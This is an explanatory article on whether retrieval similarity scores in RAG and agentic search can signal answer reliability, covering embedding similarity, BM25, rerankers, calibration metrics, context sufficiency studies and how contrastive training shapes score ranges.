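# Can retrieval similarity scores tell an AI agent whether an answer is reliable?

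## What is a retrieval score, and how does it reach an agent?

A retrieval score is a number that a search system gives each passage it returns to indicate how well the passage matches the query. Search engines use these scores to sort their results, and hardly anyone else looked at them until language models began reading the results. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents, pastes the top-ranked passages into a language model's prompt and asks the model to answer from them. An AI agent runs its own searches, reads the results and acts on them, often with nobody checking in between.

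Such an agent could use some sign of when its answer is reliable, and the retrieval score is the easiest candidate to obtain because every search already produces one. The score measures how well two texts match, and the retriever computes it before the answer exists. A score of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean the agent can be 85% sure of its answer, although the score is easy to mistake for a probability because it often lies between 0 and 1.

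### One question through the pipeline

OpenAI's guide to its Retrieval API, a hosted search service for developers, uses the sample question "How many woodchucks are allowed per passenger?"

Before any questions arrive, the service splits each uploaded file into chunks. By default, each chunk is 800 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and shares 400 tokens with the next. An embedding model then turns every chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. For example, BGE-M3, the open model used as the baseline in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (Tatar and Şener, 2026), produces 1,024 numbers per text. When a question arrives, the service embeds it too and looks for the stored embeddings closest to it. This kind of system is called a dense retriever, and it is trained to place texts with related meanings near each other. Because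 it encodes queries and passages separately, it can embed the whole collection once and reuse those embeddings for every later query.

"Closest" usually means one of two things. The inner product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

$$q \cdot d = \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i d_i$$

Cosine similarity divides that sum by the lengths of the two vectors, so that only their directions count:

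$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}, \qquad \lVert q \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^2}$$

For example, a query at (0.6, 0.8) and a passage at (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so their inner product and cosine are both 0.96. Doubling the passage's vector to (1.6, 1.2) doubles the inner product to 1.92 but leaves the cosine at 0.96. Cosine always lies between -1 and 1, while the inner product has no fixed limits. Many systems scale every embedding to length 1, as Tatar and Şener do, so that the two formulas agree.

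OpenAI's guide also gives example scores for the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 gets a cosine of 0.65, though it contains none of the question's words. A sentence naming Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon gets 0.43, and one about eating a delicious moon cake gets 0.28. Simple word overlap reverses this order, so the embedding ranks these sentences better than word overlap does. But the scores would be odd as measures of confidence, because the sentence that answers the question gets only 0.65 and the one about cake is well above zero.

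The woodchuck query returns a list of chunks (ten at most, by default), each with its text, file name and score. In OpenAI's sample response, a chunk from a woodchuck policy scores 0.85 and contains the answer, two per passenger. A chunk from some transport guidelines scores 0.75 but only says to follow the transport authority's rules on woodchucks, without giving a number. The program then pastes the chunks into a prompt with the question, and a language model writes the reply. These scores are examples from documentation, not measurements, but if the policy file were missing, the guidelines would come first with a fairly high score of 0.75, and the model would have no chunk that gives the limit.

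Plain RAG stops after one search. In agentic RAG, the model decides when to search, what to search for and when to stop. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between fixed, one-shot retrieval and retrieval that the model steers as it reasons. An agent that got only the guidelines might rephrase the question and search again. Its final answer can then rest on several searches, each with its own set of scores.

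### Word matching and rerankers

Some retrieval scores come from matching words rather than comparing embeddings. BM25, an older method still in wide use, adds points for each query word that occurs in the passage. A word adds more points if it is rare in the collection or occurs repeatedly in the passage (with diminishing returns), and fewer if the passage is long. The score is a sum over the query's words (Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues, 2026, *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*), so a longer query has more chances to collect points.

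A reranker is a slower model that reads the query and a passage together, so it may detect that a passage mentions woodchucks without giving a limit. Running it on a whole collection would take far too long, so it rescores a shortlist from a faster method. If the faster method missed the right passage, the reranker can't recover it.

Many products run word matching and embeddings side by side and merge the results. A common recipe, reciprocal rank fusion, ignores the original scores altogether. It gives each passage 1/(rank + k) points for its place in each list, with k typically 60, and adds the points up. One product can therefore return four kinds of number, as Microsoft's *Relevance scoring in hybrid search using Reciprocal Rank Fusion (RRF)* sets out for Azure AI Search:

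| Search method in Azure | What the score is | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching | BM25 sum | no upper limit |
| Embeddings | rescaled cosine | 0.333 to 1 |
| Both, fused | sum of 1/(rank + k) | at most about 0.033 for two lists with k = 60 |
| Reranker | relevance grade from a model | 0 to 4 |

The best possible match can score 4 under one method and 0.033 under another. With cosine, even a passage unrelated to the query scores at least one third.

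### What the score does to an agent

The simplest use of a score is as a cutoff. OpenAI lets developers set a `score_threshold` between 0 and 1 and warns that a high setting may exclude some useful chunks. A threshold of 0.8 would admit the woodchuck policy but exclude the transport guidelines. The language model receives only the chunks that pass, with no indication that others were removed. According to Cloudflare's *Result filtering*, which documents a similar search service, the service generates no response if no chunk reaches the `match_threshold`. When a developer combines word matching with embeddings, Cloudflare applies the threshold to the embedding score but returns the fused score, so the returned scores are the wrong basis for choosing a cutoff.

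A score can also feed a routing rule, which decides whether the agent answers, searches again or declines. For example, a developer might have the agent rephrase its query whenever the top score falls below 0.6. *EverydayGPT* (2026) describes a more careful rule that uses both the distance from the question to the nearest passage (smaller means closer) and the system's confidence in the answer it has extracted from the text. A large distance marks the question as outside the system's domain. If the extraction looks adequate, the system answers straight from the passage, and if not, it falls back on a language model. The rule includes confidence because distance alone doesn't measure whether the extracted text responds to the question.

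A system can use similarity scores to route a query before it retrieves any passages. The system in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) compares each incoming query with examples of valid and invalid queries, and rejects it unless it is similar enough to the valid ones. According to the paper, the hard part is deciding what "similar enough" means. Other routers don't use similarity scores. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) covers systems that ask the model whether it can answer without searching, and search only if the response is no. This takes little compute, but models judge this poorly. A method called Rowen instead rephrases the question and checks whether the answers agree.

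Finally, the score can reach the model as text. Tavily sells web search for AI agents, and its *LangChain* page explains how to use that search with the LangChain agent-building framework. The page includes the raw output for a query about what happened at the last Wimbledon, where each result has a `score` field. The top result, at 0.62, is a Wikipedia snippet about the cancellation of the 2020 tournament. A news report on Carlos Alcaraz beating Novak Djokovic in the men's final comes second, at 0.52, although it looks much closer to what the user wanted. The page then shows how to give the same search tool to an agent.

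A few lines of formatting code can determine whether the model receives a score. OpenAI's sample code copies the file names and text into the prompt but leaves out the scores. Experiments are needed to find out whether a score affects the model's output when it is included.

### What vendors say the number means

Most vendor documentation says little about what the score means. OpenAI's *Search vector store*, the technical reference for the search call, defines it as "The similarity score for the result." AWS's *KnowledgeBaseRetrievalResult*, the equivalent page for Amazon's Bedrock service, defines it as "The level of relevance of the result to the query." Both definitions concern the match between a result and a query, and neither mentions the answer or a probability.

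Reranker vendors explain more. Cohere's *Best Practices for using Rerank* says that scores run from 0 to 1, depend on the query and are meant for ranking. It warns against taking the values at face value, since a document at 0.91 need not be twice as relevant as one at 0.04. It advises developers who want a cutoff to collect 30 to 50 typical queries of their own, pair each with a borderline document, and use the average score as a guide. Microsoft's *Semantic ranking in Azure AI Search* gives the strongest definition, in which a 4 means that the document is highly relevant and "answers the question completely". This goes well beyond similarity to claim sufficiency, meaning that the text contains enough to answer from, but it doesn't claim that the document is correct. Microsoft adds that the distribution of scores shifts slightly with server conditions and has shifted with model updates,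 so thresholds shouldn't be too fine.

Sometimes a provider replaces the whole model. On August 1, 2026, Pinecone, which hosts search infrastructure, began sending requests for one Cohere reranker to its successor. It told customers beforehand that the new model returns different scores and that they should re-tune any hard-coded thresholds. An agent with a cutoff of 0.7 in its code could start behaving differently that day, even with the same documents and questions.

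Relevance scores are sometimes labeled "confidence". Tavily (2025), in its help page *Post-Processing Tavily Search Results*, defines its score as relevance to the query and says that no fixed threshold separates useful results from useless ones. Yet it also recommends sorting by score to prioritize "high-confidence matches". LangChain's connector for Bedrock takes the field that AWS defines as a level of relevance and, without changing the number, filters on it with a setting named `min_score_confidence`. Amazon's Kendra search service does report confidence, in buckets, but AWS's *retrieve* page describes these as a relative ranking of how confident Kendra is that a passage is relevant.

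A few newer services return what they call a probability. Tatar and Şener tested two of them, OpenAI's Decisions and a competitor, Jev, by asking whether a document was relevant to a scientific claim. They counted contradicting evidence as relevant, so a document that refutes the claim could correctly score close to 1. They used the probabilities only to rank documents and did not check whether the values were accurate.

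### Ranking well and getting the odds right

A score can be good at discrimination but poor at calibration, or the reverse. Discrimination is how well the score ranks successes above failures. Calibration is how closely its values, read as probabilities, match what happens. If a score is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 should be correct.

| Query | Top score | Answer correct? | Grade |
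|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | yes | 88 |
| 2 | 0.87 | yes | 94 |
| 3 | 0.85 | no | 52 |
| 4 | 0.83 | yes | 81 |
| 5 | 0.81 | no | 45 |
| 6 | 0.79 | no | 33 |
| 7 | 0.77 | yes | 76 |
| 8 | 0.75 | no | 24 |
| 9 | 0.73 | no | 8 |
| 10 | 0.71 | no | 15 |

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With four correct answers and six wrong ones, there are 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83, which is good.

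AUROC needs a yes or no for each query. Where the outcome is a matter of degree, researchers often use Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings and runs from -1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). Without ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where δ is the difference between a query's two ranks and n is the number of queries. Query 7, for instance, is seventh by score and fourth by grade, so it contributes 9 to the sum. The whole table adds up to 20, and ρ comes to 0.88.

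As probabilities, the same scores are badly off. They average 0.80, and only 40% of the answers are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this kind of gap. It sorts the queries into groups with similar scores, takes the difference between average score and success rate in each group, and averages the differences, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n} \left| \text{average score}_b - \text{success rate}_b \right|$$

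The five queries above 0.80 average 0.85, and 60% of them succeed. The five below average 0.75, and 20% succeed. The gaps are 0.25 and 0.55, which makes the ECE 0.40. Zero would be perfect. (The result depends partly on how one draws the groups, and real tests use far more than ten queries.)

Halving every score in the table keeps the order the same, so AUROC and ρ don't change, but the ECE, computed with the same two groups, falls from 0.40 to about 0.18. Giving every query a score of 0.40 reduces the ECE to zero, because 40% of the answers are correct, but it also reduces the AUROC to 0.5, because the score no longer separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Poor calibration is tolerable for an agent that only has to pick the most promising of several results, but an agent that has to decide whether an answer is safe to act on also needs to know how likely the answer is to be correct.

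Both kinds of measure also depend on what counts as a success. In the table, a success is a correct answer. Abdallah and colleagues, who compute AUROC for the top score from each of 14 retrievers, count a query as a success when a passage already known to be relevant appears near the top of the results, whether or not a language model would then answer correctly.

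## What lies between a high score and a correct answer?

Treating a similarity score of 0.85 as a sign that the answer is correct assumes that similar passages are relevant, that relevant passages contain enough information to answer the question, that the model uses them properly, and that their content is true. Any of these assumptions can fail while the score stays high.

The woodchuck question from OpenAI's guide shows how the terms differ:

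| Term | Question | In the woodchuck example |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | How close are the embeddings of query and passage? | 0.75 for the transport guidelines |
| Relevance | Does the passage bear on the query's topic or need? | The guidelines do, because they cover woodchucks |
| Sufficiency | Do the retrieved passages contain enough to answer? | Not without the policy file, which gives the limit |
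| Utility | How much better is the answer with the passages than without them? | Much better, if the model couldn't have known the limit |
| Correctness | Is the final answer true? | Only if the model gives the limit that currently applies |

Utility depends on which language model writes the answer, and correctness depends on the facts. The retriever has neither when it computes the score.

### Close matches without the answer

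*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether retrievers prefer passages that contain the answer. One question was who publishes the video game Assassin's Creed Unity. One passage repeats the game's name and mentions its mixed reviews. The other names the publisher, Ubisoft, but surrounds that sentence with unrelated text about a Nigerian town. Across 250 pairs like this, eight retrievers scored the passage with the answer higher only 0.4% to 8.0% of the time.

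The researchers made these pairs hard on purpose by combining retrievers' preferences for short passages, repeated names, exact wording and material near the start, which they had also measured separately. When the two passages differed only in whether the opening sentence contained the answer, the better retrievers tended to prefer the one with the answer. Failure rates on ordinary documents should therefore be far lower, but the same preferences still affect the scores. *NONSENSE* (2026) gives a more extreme case, in which meaningless strings outrank relevant evidence.

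A passage can also be about the right subject but omit the fact needed to answer the question. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026) gives the example of a question about who won the most NBA MVP awards. A passage known to be relevant describes a player who won the award a record six times but doesn't name him. The quoted text starts in the middle of a sentence, so the name may have been in the previous chunk.

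Some questions need more than one passage. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of asking when the director of *Parasite* was born. To work this out, a model needs one passage that names Bong Joon-ho as the director and another that gives his birth year. If the search returns the first passage along with one about the film's awards, both are relevant, but together they don't answer the question. A retriever scores each passage separately, so its scores don't measure whether the whole set is sufficient. Chen and colleagues also point out that a semantic search always returns its top few passages, even when the answer isn't in the collection.

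### Good evidence, wrong answer

A model can give the wrong verdict even when the search finds all the evidence it needs. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, studied this situation by checking 293 claims against small collections in which almost any search reaches the evidence. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search returned a sentence that contradicts this, and the model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" in the verdict field. A validation rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because it had no supporting passage.

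The system gave that same verdict on 34 claims that the evidence could have settled. For 33 of them, the model had the complete evidence in its prompt, so better search could not have fixed these errors. The model itself abstained in 15 of these cases, and a validation rule overturned its decision in the other 18.

The collections were artificially easy, though, and the model was fairly small, with 9 billion parameters. When the researchers switched to full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, so finding the evidence is still a large part of the problem in realistic conditions.

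### False and outdated passages

Similarity scores carry little information about truth. In *Fact or Facsimile?*, Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) gave retrievers the opening of a factual text and four continuations, one true and three that each differed from it in a single detail. After an opening about Britain's Telegraph Acts, for example, the true continuation refers to a "Telegraph Bill" and a false one to a "Wireless Bill". Retrievers typically gave the true continuation the highest score 25% to 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The language models these retrievers were built from picked it 60% to 70% of the time, so training for search seems to have removed much of their factual knowledge. When the researchers reworded the true continuations that one retriever had picked correctly, its accuracy on them fell to about 30%.

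A false passage can therefore outscore a true one if its wording is closer to the query. Fayyaz and colleagues added a sentence with a plausible wrong answer to their repetitive passages. The retrievers scored these false passages higher than the passages with the right answer every time, and GPT-4o answered less accurately with the false passages than with no passage.

A high-scoring passage can be wrong even if nobody planted it, because true passages go out of date. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a policy whose time limit changes from 30 days to 60. The old and new versions have almost the same cosine similarity to a question about the limit. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) compared stored facts, such as "the service runs on port 8000", with later facts that contradicted them, such as a move to port 8080. The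 average cosine similarity was 0.812 for contradictions and 0.800 for rephrasings of the same fact. This is weak evidence that contradictions score higher, because the comparison covers only 22 contradictions and 32 rephrasings, and Yadav's company develops a product for this problem. It makes sense that the averages are close, though, since changing one number in a sentence alters its wording less than rephrasing it does.

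Language models often follow an outdated passage even when they can answer correctly without it. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, such as the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies under *Chevron*. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly without retrieval and asked them again with an outdated document. Llama and Qwen, two families of open models, then got 30% and 37% of them wrong, respectively. When the document was current, models followed it in 97% to 100% of trials.

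In a separate test on 50 reversals, the researchers kept the old evidence the same and changed the date on which the model had to answer. Models adjusted only slightly. But when the prompt stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. An agent might do much better with that information, but a similarity score doesn't include it.

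Asking a model to check that it has enough information doesn't solve the problem either. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, took a passage that names Tami Lynn as the singer of a song and changed the name to Anne Archer. The altered passage is still fluent, relevant and sufficient for an answer, but that answer is wrong. Setiawan told three small models to decline if the context didn't contain enough information. They answered at most 3% of the time when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% of the time when one passage had been altered in this way.

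### Right answers despite poor retrieval

A relevant passage can also cause an error the model wouldn't have made without it. In the NBA example, the model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar when it had no passages, but got the answer wrong when given the relevant passage that left out his name.

Utility captures this. Tian and colleagues define it as the quality of the answer with the retrieved passages minus the quality of the answer without them:

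$$U = \text{quality}(\text{answer with passages}) - \text{quality}(\text{answer without passages})$$

If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the NBA passage has a utility of -1. A passage that supplies a fact the model lacked has a utility of 1. If the model would have been right anyway, even a relevant, sufficient and true passage has a utility of 0. The same passage can therefore be valuable to one model and useless to another, although its similarity score is identical for both. (In their experiments, Tian and colleagues measured quality by word overlap with a reference answer, so utility could also take values in between.)

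Discarding low-scoring passages can therefore be risky. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) removed chunks that scored below a threshold and had a second model judge whether the answers were consistent. They scored the chunks with BM25 rather than embeddings. Filtering raised the share of consistent answers on 9 of 13 datasets, with the best result an increase from 53.0% to 59.5%. But the share fell from 59.7% to 49.5% and from 65.3% to 49.7% on two sets of financial questions, where correct sources did not reliably get high scores.

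### The sufficient-context study

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how often a model is right when it has enough information and how often it is right when it doesn't. They call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. That answer need not be correct, so one can apply the definition without knowing the right answer. A passage with Anne Archer's name in place of Tami Lynn's would still count as sufficient.

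The researchers first labeled 115 difficult examples by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of their labels, and they used it to label three larger sets of questions. FreshQA has 452 questions about facts that can change, with web pages people selected to support the answers. The researchers also took 500 questions each from Musique and HotpotQA, which often require combining facts from several passages. The context was sufficient for 77.4% of the FreshQA questions but only about 45% of the others.

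Four models then answered the questions, and another model compared their answers with the reference answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with sufficient context and then with insufficient context.

| Model | FreshQA | Musique | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 / 41.2 | 83.4 / 49.5 | 67.5 / 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1 / 44.1 | 83.4 / 61.4 | 71.9 / 59.5 |
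| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 / 33.3 | 74.0 / 40.4 | 66.7 / 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 / 6.9 | 23.3 / 10.1 | 64.1 / 37.9 |

Sufficient context helped every model on every dataset. But the three stronger models still failed on 11% to 33% of the questions for which they had enough information, and they answered a third to three fifths correctly when they didn't. Joren and colleagues attribute most of the correct answers without sufficient context to knowledge from the models' training. Others were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, labeling mistakes, or answers that combined partial information from the context with knowledge from training.

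Memory helps much less when questions depend on the context. On the 115 hand-labeled examples, which the researchers chose for this reason, the same three models were right 82.5% to 85.7% of the time with sufficient context but only 9.6% to 23.1% of the time without it. An agent that searches a company's private files probably faces questions more like these. The models date from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date.

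Retrieval made the models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved passages and 52% with them. Declining whenever the context is insufficient would lose many correct answers, so Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when to answer. This raised the share of given answers that were correct, with a maximum gain of 2% to 10% depending on the model.

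Later studies suggest that sufficiency is harder to judge than one would expect from the 93%. Chen and colleagues built matched pairs of sufficient and insufficient contexts, for example by replacing one necessary passage with a related one. When they ran Joren and colleagues' prompt on a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, it ranked the sufficient context above the insufficient one 78.4% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance is 50%. Chen and colleagues' own scorer, which combines three small models, reached 83.7%. UPR, a method that scores relevance, reached 72.1%, so relevance carries some information about sufficiency.

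Testing whether a score can separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones is not very informative unless the two kinds of question are similar. On one dataset, counting how many of the question's words appear in the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones 99.3% of the time. When the unanswerable questions were ones people had written about the same passage, the figure fell to 57.3%.

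Chen and colleagues also told 12 models, none larger than 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered in 40.0% to 99.3% of such cases, far above Setiawan's figure of at most 3%. A likely reason is that many of Chen and colleagues' contexts contain most of the necessary evidence, which makes it harder to notice what is missing. The prompts and models also differed.

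The yes-or-no label is also a problem because, as *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out, a model may need to answer one part of a question and decline another. The paper cites a newer benchmark by Zhang and Wu that grades evidence on five levels, including one for partial support from which a reader can still infer the answer.

### How much better retrieval helps

The two success rates combine into an overall chance of a correct answer. If S means that the context is sufficient, then

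$$P(\text{correct}) = P(S)\,P(\text{correct} \mid S) + P(\text{not } S)\,P(\text{correct} \mid \text{not } S)$$

A model might be right 85% of the time with sufficient context and 45% of the time without it, which is close to Gemini 1.5 Pro on Musique or GPT-4o on FreshQA. If half of its searches return sufficient context, its chance of being correct is 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.65. If better retrieval raises that share to 80%, the chance becomes 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.77. If every search returned sufficient context, the chance would still be only 0.85. Raising sufficiency from 50% to 80% raises correctness by only 12 points because each search that improves adds only the difference between 0.85 and 0.45.

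Retrieval matters more when the model can't fall back on memory. With Gemini's rates on the hand-labeled examples, 84.1% and 9.6%, the same improvement raises correctness from 0.47 to 0.69. (Both calculations assume that the two rates stay fixed as retrieval improves. They might not, since the questions that a better retriever newly covers could be unusually hard or easy.)

The formula also limits how well a retrieval score that detects only sufficiency can predict correctness. Suppose a score identified sufficient contexts perfectly, and half of all contexts were sufficient. If the model answered correctly at a rate of 0.85 with sufficient context and 0.45 without it, 65% of the correct answers and 21% of the wrong ones would come from sufficient contexts. The score's AUROC would be 1 for sufficiency but only 0.72 for correctness. Similarity scores identify sufficient contexts much less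 accurately than this hypothetical score.

A sufficient context can still be false or outdated, and the 0.85 chance of a correct answer from a sufficient context includes those cases. Suppose a tenth of the sufficient contexts go out of date, and the model gets all of those questions wrong. The 0.85 falls to 0.765, and with 80% of contexts sufficient, the overall chance of a correct answer drops from 0.77 to 0.70. That cancels more than half of the gain from better retrieval. Every similarity score stays the same, because neither the questions nor the documents have changed.

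## Why can a similarity score not be read as a probability?

Even if every similar passage contained a true answer, a score of 0.85 would not mean an 85% probability. Retrievers learn by comparing passages for the same query, so training shapes which passage scores higher and by how much, but does little to determine whether that query's scores lie around 0.8 or 0.6. Score ranges also differ between models, so a cosine similarity of 0.8 can indicate a close match with one model and very little with another.

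### How a retriever learns its scores

Training an embedding model starts with pairs of texts that belong together. The Hugging Face model card for *Multilingual-E5-base*, an open model from the widely used E5 family, lists about five billion such pairs for the first stage. These include web page titles with the page's content, Reddit comments with their replies, and sentences with their translations. A much smaller second stage uses labeled data, such as 500,000 examples from MS MARCO, a collection of web queries with relevant passages. *Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models* (2025) describes these two stages as the general method.

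A single training step goes like this:

1. The program draws a batch of pairs, for example the woodchuck question with its policy and 63 other questions with their own passages.
2. The model embeds all the texts, and the program computes the similarity of every question to every passage.
3. For each question, its own passage counts as right and the other 63 count as wrong. In the second stage, the program adds hard negatives, which are wrong passages that look relevant, such as the transport guidelines.
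4. A formula called the loss turns the scores into a penalty, which is small when the right passage scores well above the wrong ones.
5. The program adjusts the model slightly to reduce the penalty and moves on to the next batch.

Hard negatives, which are wrong passages that closely resemble relevant ones, matter because a model learns little from wrong passages on unrelated topics. According to *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a model trained only with easy negatives may later fail to separate relevant passages from hard negatives.

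Researchers call this contrastive learning. The usual loss, InfoNCE, first converts one query's scores into shares that add up to 1, an operation known as a softmax. The share of the right passage is

$$p = \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k^-/\tau}}$$

where s⁺ is the score of the right passage, the s⁻ are the scores of the K wrong ones, and τ is the temperature, a number that the developers usually fix before training. The loss is −ln p, which is close to zero when the right passage gets almost the whole share and grows as its share shrinks.

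Suppose the temperature is 0.05, as in *Training LLMs to be Better Text Embedders through Bidirectional Reconstruction* (2025), and there are two candidates, a right passage at 0.82 and a wrong one at 0.72. Dividing by the temperature turns the gap of 0.10 into a gap of 2, so

$$p = \frac{e^{0.82/0.05}}{e^{0.82/0.05} + e^{0.72/0.05}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2}} \approx 0.88$$

and the loss is about 0.13.

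This 88% is the probability that the first passage is the right one, assuming that exactly one of the two is right. The formula doesn't allow for both being wrong. If the policy file is missing and the candidates are the transport guidelines at 0.82 and a cafeteria menu at 0.72, the guidelines still get 88%. A single candidate gets 100% whatever its score.

The percentage also depends on how many candidates there are. A right passage at 0.82 gets 80% when it competes with 99 wrong ones at 0.52, but 4% when it competes with 9,999 wrong ones at the same 0.52. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Generative Retrieval Overcome the Limitations of Dense Retrieval?*, find that the gap between the log-probability computed over a training batch and the one computed over the whole collection grows roughly with log(N/K), where N is the size of the collection and K is the number of candidates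 in training. Training with more or harder candidates narrows the gap, but a developer can rarely train against millions of passages at once. So a system that reported the softmax share instead of the cosine would still not give a reliable probability.

### Adding a constant to one query's scores

Now take another query, whose right passage scores 0.62 and whose wrong passage scores 0.52. The gap is again 0.10, so the right passage again gets 88% and the loss is again 0.13. The same thing happens with any number of candidates. Adding a constant c to all of a query's scores multiplies every term in the formula by the same factor, which cancels:

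$$\frac{e^{(s^+ + c)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{(s_j + c)/\tau}} = \frac{e^{c/\tau}\, e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{c/\tau} \sum_{j} e^{s_j/\tau}} = \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The sum runs over all the candidates, including the right one. Sheikholeslami, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Optimizing What Matters* that the total loss stays the same even if each query has a different constant added to its scores. The loss therefore rewards the right differences within a query, but it does not directly train the model to put scores from different queries on the same level.

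Adding a constant to all of a query's scores doesn't change the order of its results, so it makes no difference to a search engine that only sorts them. But it can change which results pass a cutoff. A cutoff of 0.70 accepts both passages for the first query, including the wrong one, and rejects both for the second, including the right one. Across the two queries, the right passage scores higher than the wrong one in three of the four possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75 even though the ranking within each query is perfect.

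Sheikholeslami and colleagues illustrate the problem with two questions, one about why the sky is blue and one about why the seasons differ between hemispheres. The relevant passage for the seasons question scores 0.82, but irrelevant passages for the sky question score higher, so any cutoff that keeps the relevant passage also keeps those irrelevant passages. Adding 0.03 to every score for the seasons question would have reduced the problem, but it would not have changed the training loss.

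### How far the argument goes

Cosines can't exceed 1, which limits how far a query's scores can shift together. If its best passage scores 0.82, the scores can rise by at most 0.18. Sheikholeslami and colleagues also prove that the separation between right and wrong passages across queries can become arbitrarily poor without changing the loss. Their proof uses constants of unlimited size, so it doesn't apply to cosines. But small shifts can still worsen the separation, because the gaps between right and wrong passages are often only a few hundredths.

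Some losses also compare scores across queries. *TeMo* (2026), a method for matching images with text, uses a common loss that trains the model both to match each image to its caption in the batch and to match each caption to its image. Raising all the scores of one image would generally change this loss, because that image would then score higher with the other captions relative to their correct images.

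Sheikholeslami and colleagues designed a loss that goes further and compares the right passage for one query with wrong passages for any query in the batch:

$$\text{loss} = \ln\left(1 + e^{-(s(q_1, p^+) - s(q_2, p^-))/\tau}\right)$$

In the example above, the second query's right passage scores 0.62, lower than the first query's wrong passage, which scores 0.72. With a temperature of 0.05, that pair adds a penalty of 2.13. If the right passage scored 0.10 higher than the wrong one instead, the penalty would be 0.13.

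Three models were trained on pairs of sentences with the standard loss and with the new one, then applied to 14 other datasets. The AUROC was computed on the pooled scores of all queries, using the 500 highest-scoring irrelevant passages for each query. The new loss raised the average AUROC modestly, from 0.51, 0.54 and 0.61 for the three models to 0.54, 0.58 and 0.65. Uneven score levels across queries only partly explain these low values, because the test uses the hardest irrelevant passages and the models often ranked passages poorly within a query too. Tuning runs with the smallest model isolate the effect better. In those runs, the new loss raised the AUROC from between 0.88 and 0.92 to 0.96 or 0.97, while ranking quality within queries barely changed.

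Even these losses don't turn scores into probabilities. They depend only on differences between scores, so adding 0.1 to every score would leave them unchanged. To fix the overall level, a loss has to treat each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no prediction. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (Bai, Jagerman and colleagues, 2022) compared such a loss with the softmax loss on Web30K, a public dataset of about 31,500 queries. Ranking quality was nearly the same, at 0.463 for the yes-or-no loss and 0.458 for softmax on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected calibration error was 0.12 for the yes-or-no loss and 0.55 for softmax. The systems in this test ranked documents by 136 numerical features rather than by embeddings, and their scores had no upper limit, so the error may be larger than it would be for cosines. But the comparison shows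 that two systems can rank about equally well when only one has scores close to usable as probabilities.

### Why scores crowd into a narrow band

The temperature helps determine how far apart a model's scores are. The table shows the right passage's share against one wrong passage for different gaps between their scores.

| Gap between the scores | Temperature 0.05 | Temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
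| 0.02 | 60% | 88% |
| 0.05 | 73% | 99.3% |
| 0.10 | 88% | 99.995% |

At a temperature of 0.01, a gap of 0.02 between similarity scores has the same effect on the loss as a gap of 0.10 at a temperature of 0.05. At the lower temperature, the loss is almost zero once the right passage scores a few hundredths higher than the others, so training does little to separate them further.

According to the E5 model card on Hugging Face, the model's cosine similarities fall between about 0.7 and 1.0. The card describes this as "a known and expected behavior" of training at a temperature of 0.01, and adds that the order of the scores matters for search, not their absolute values.

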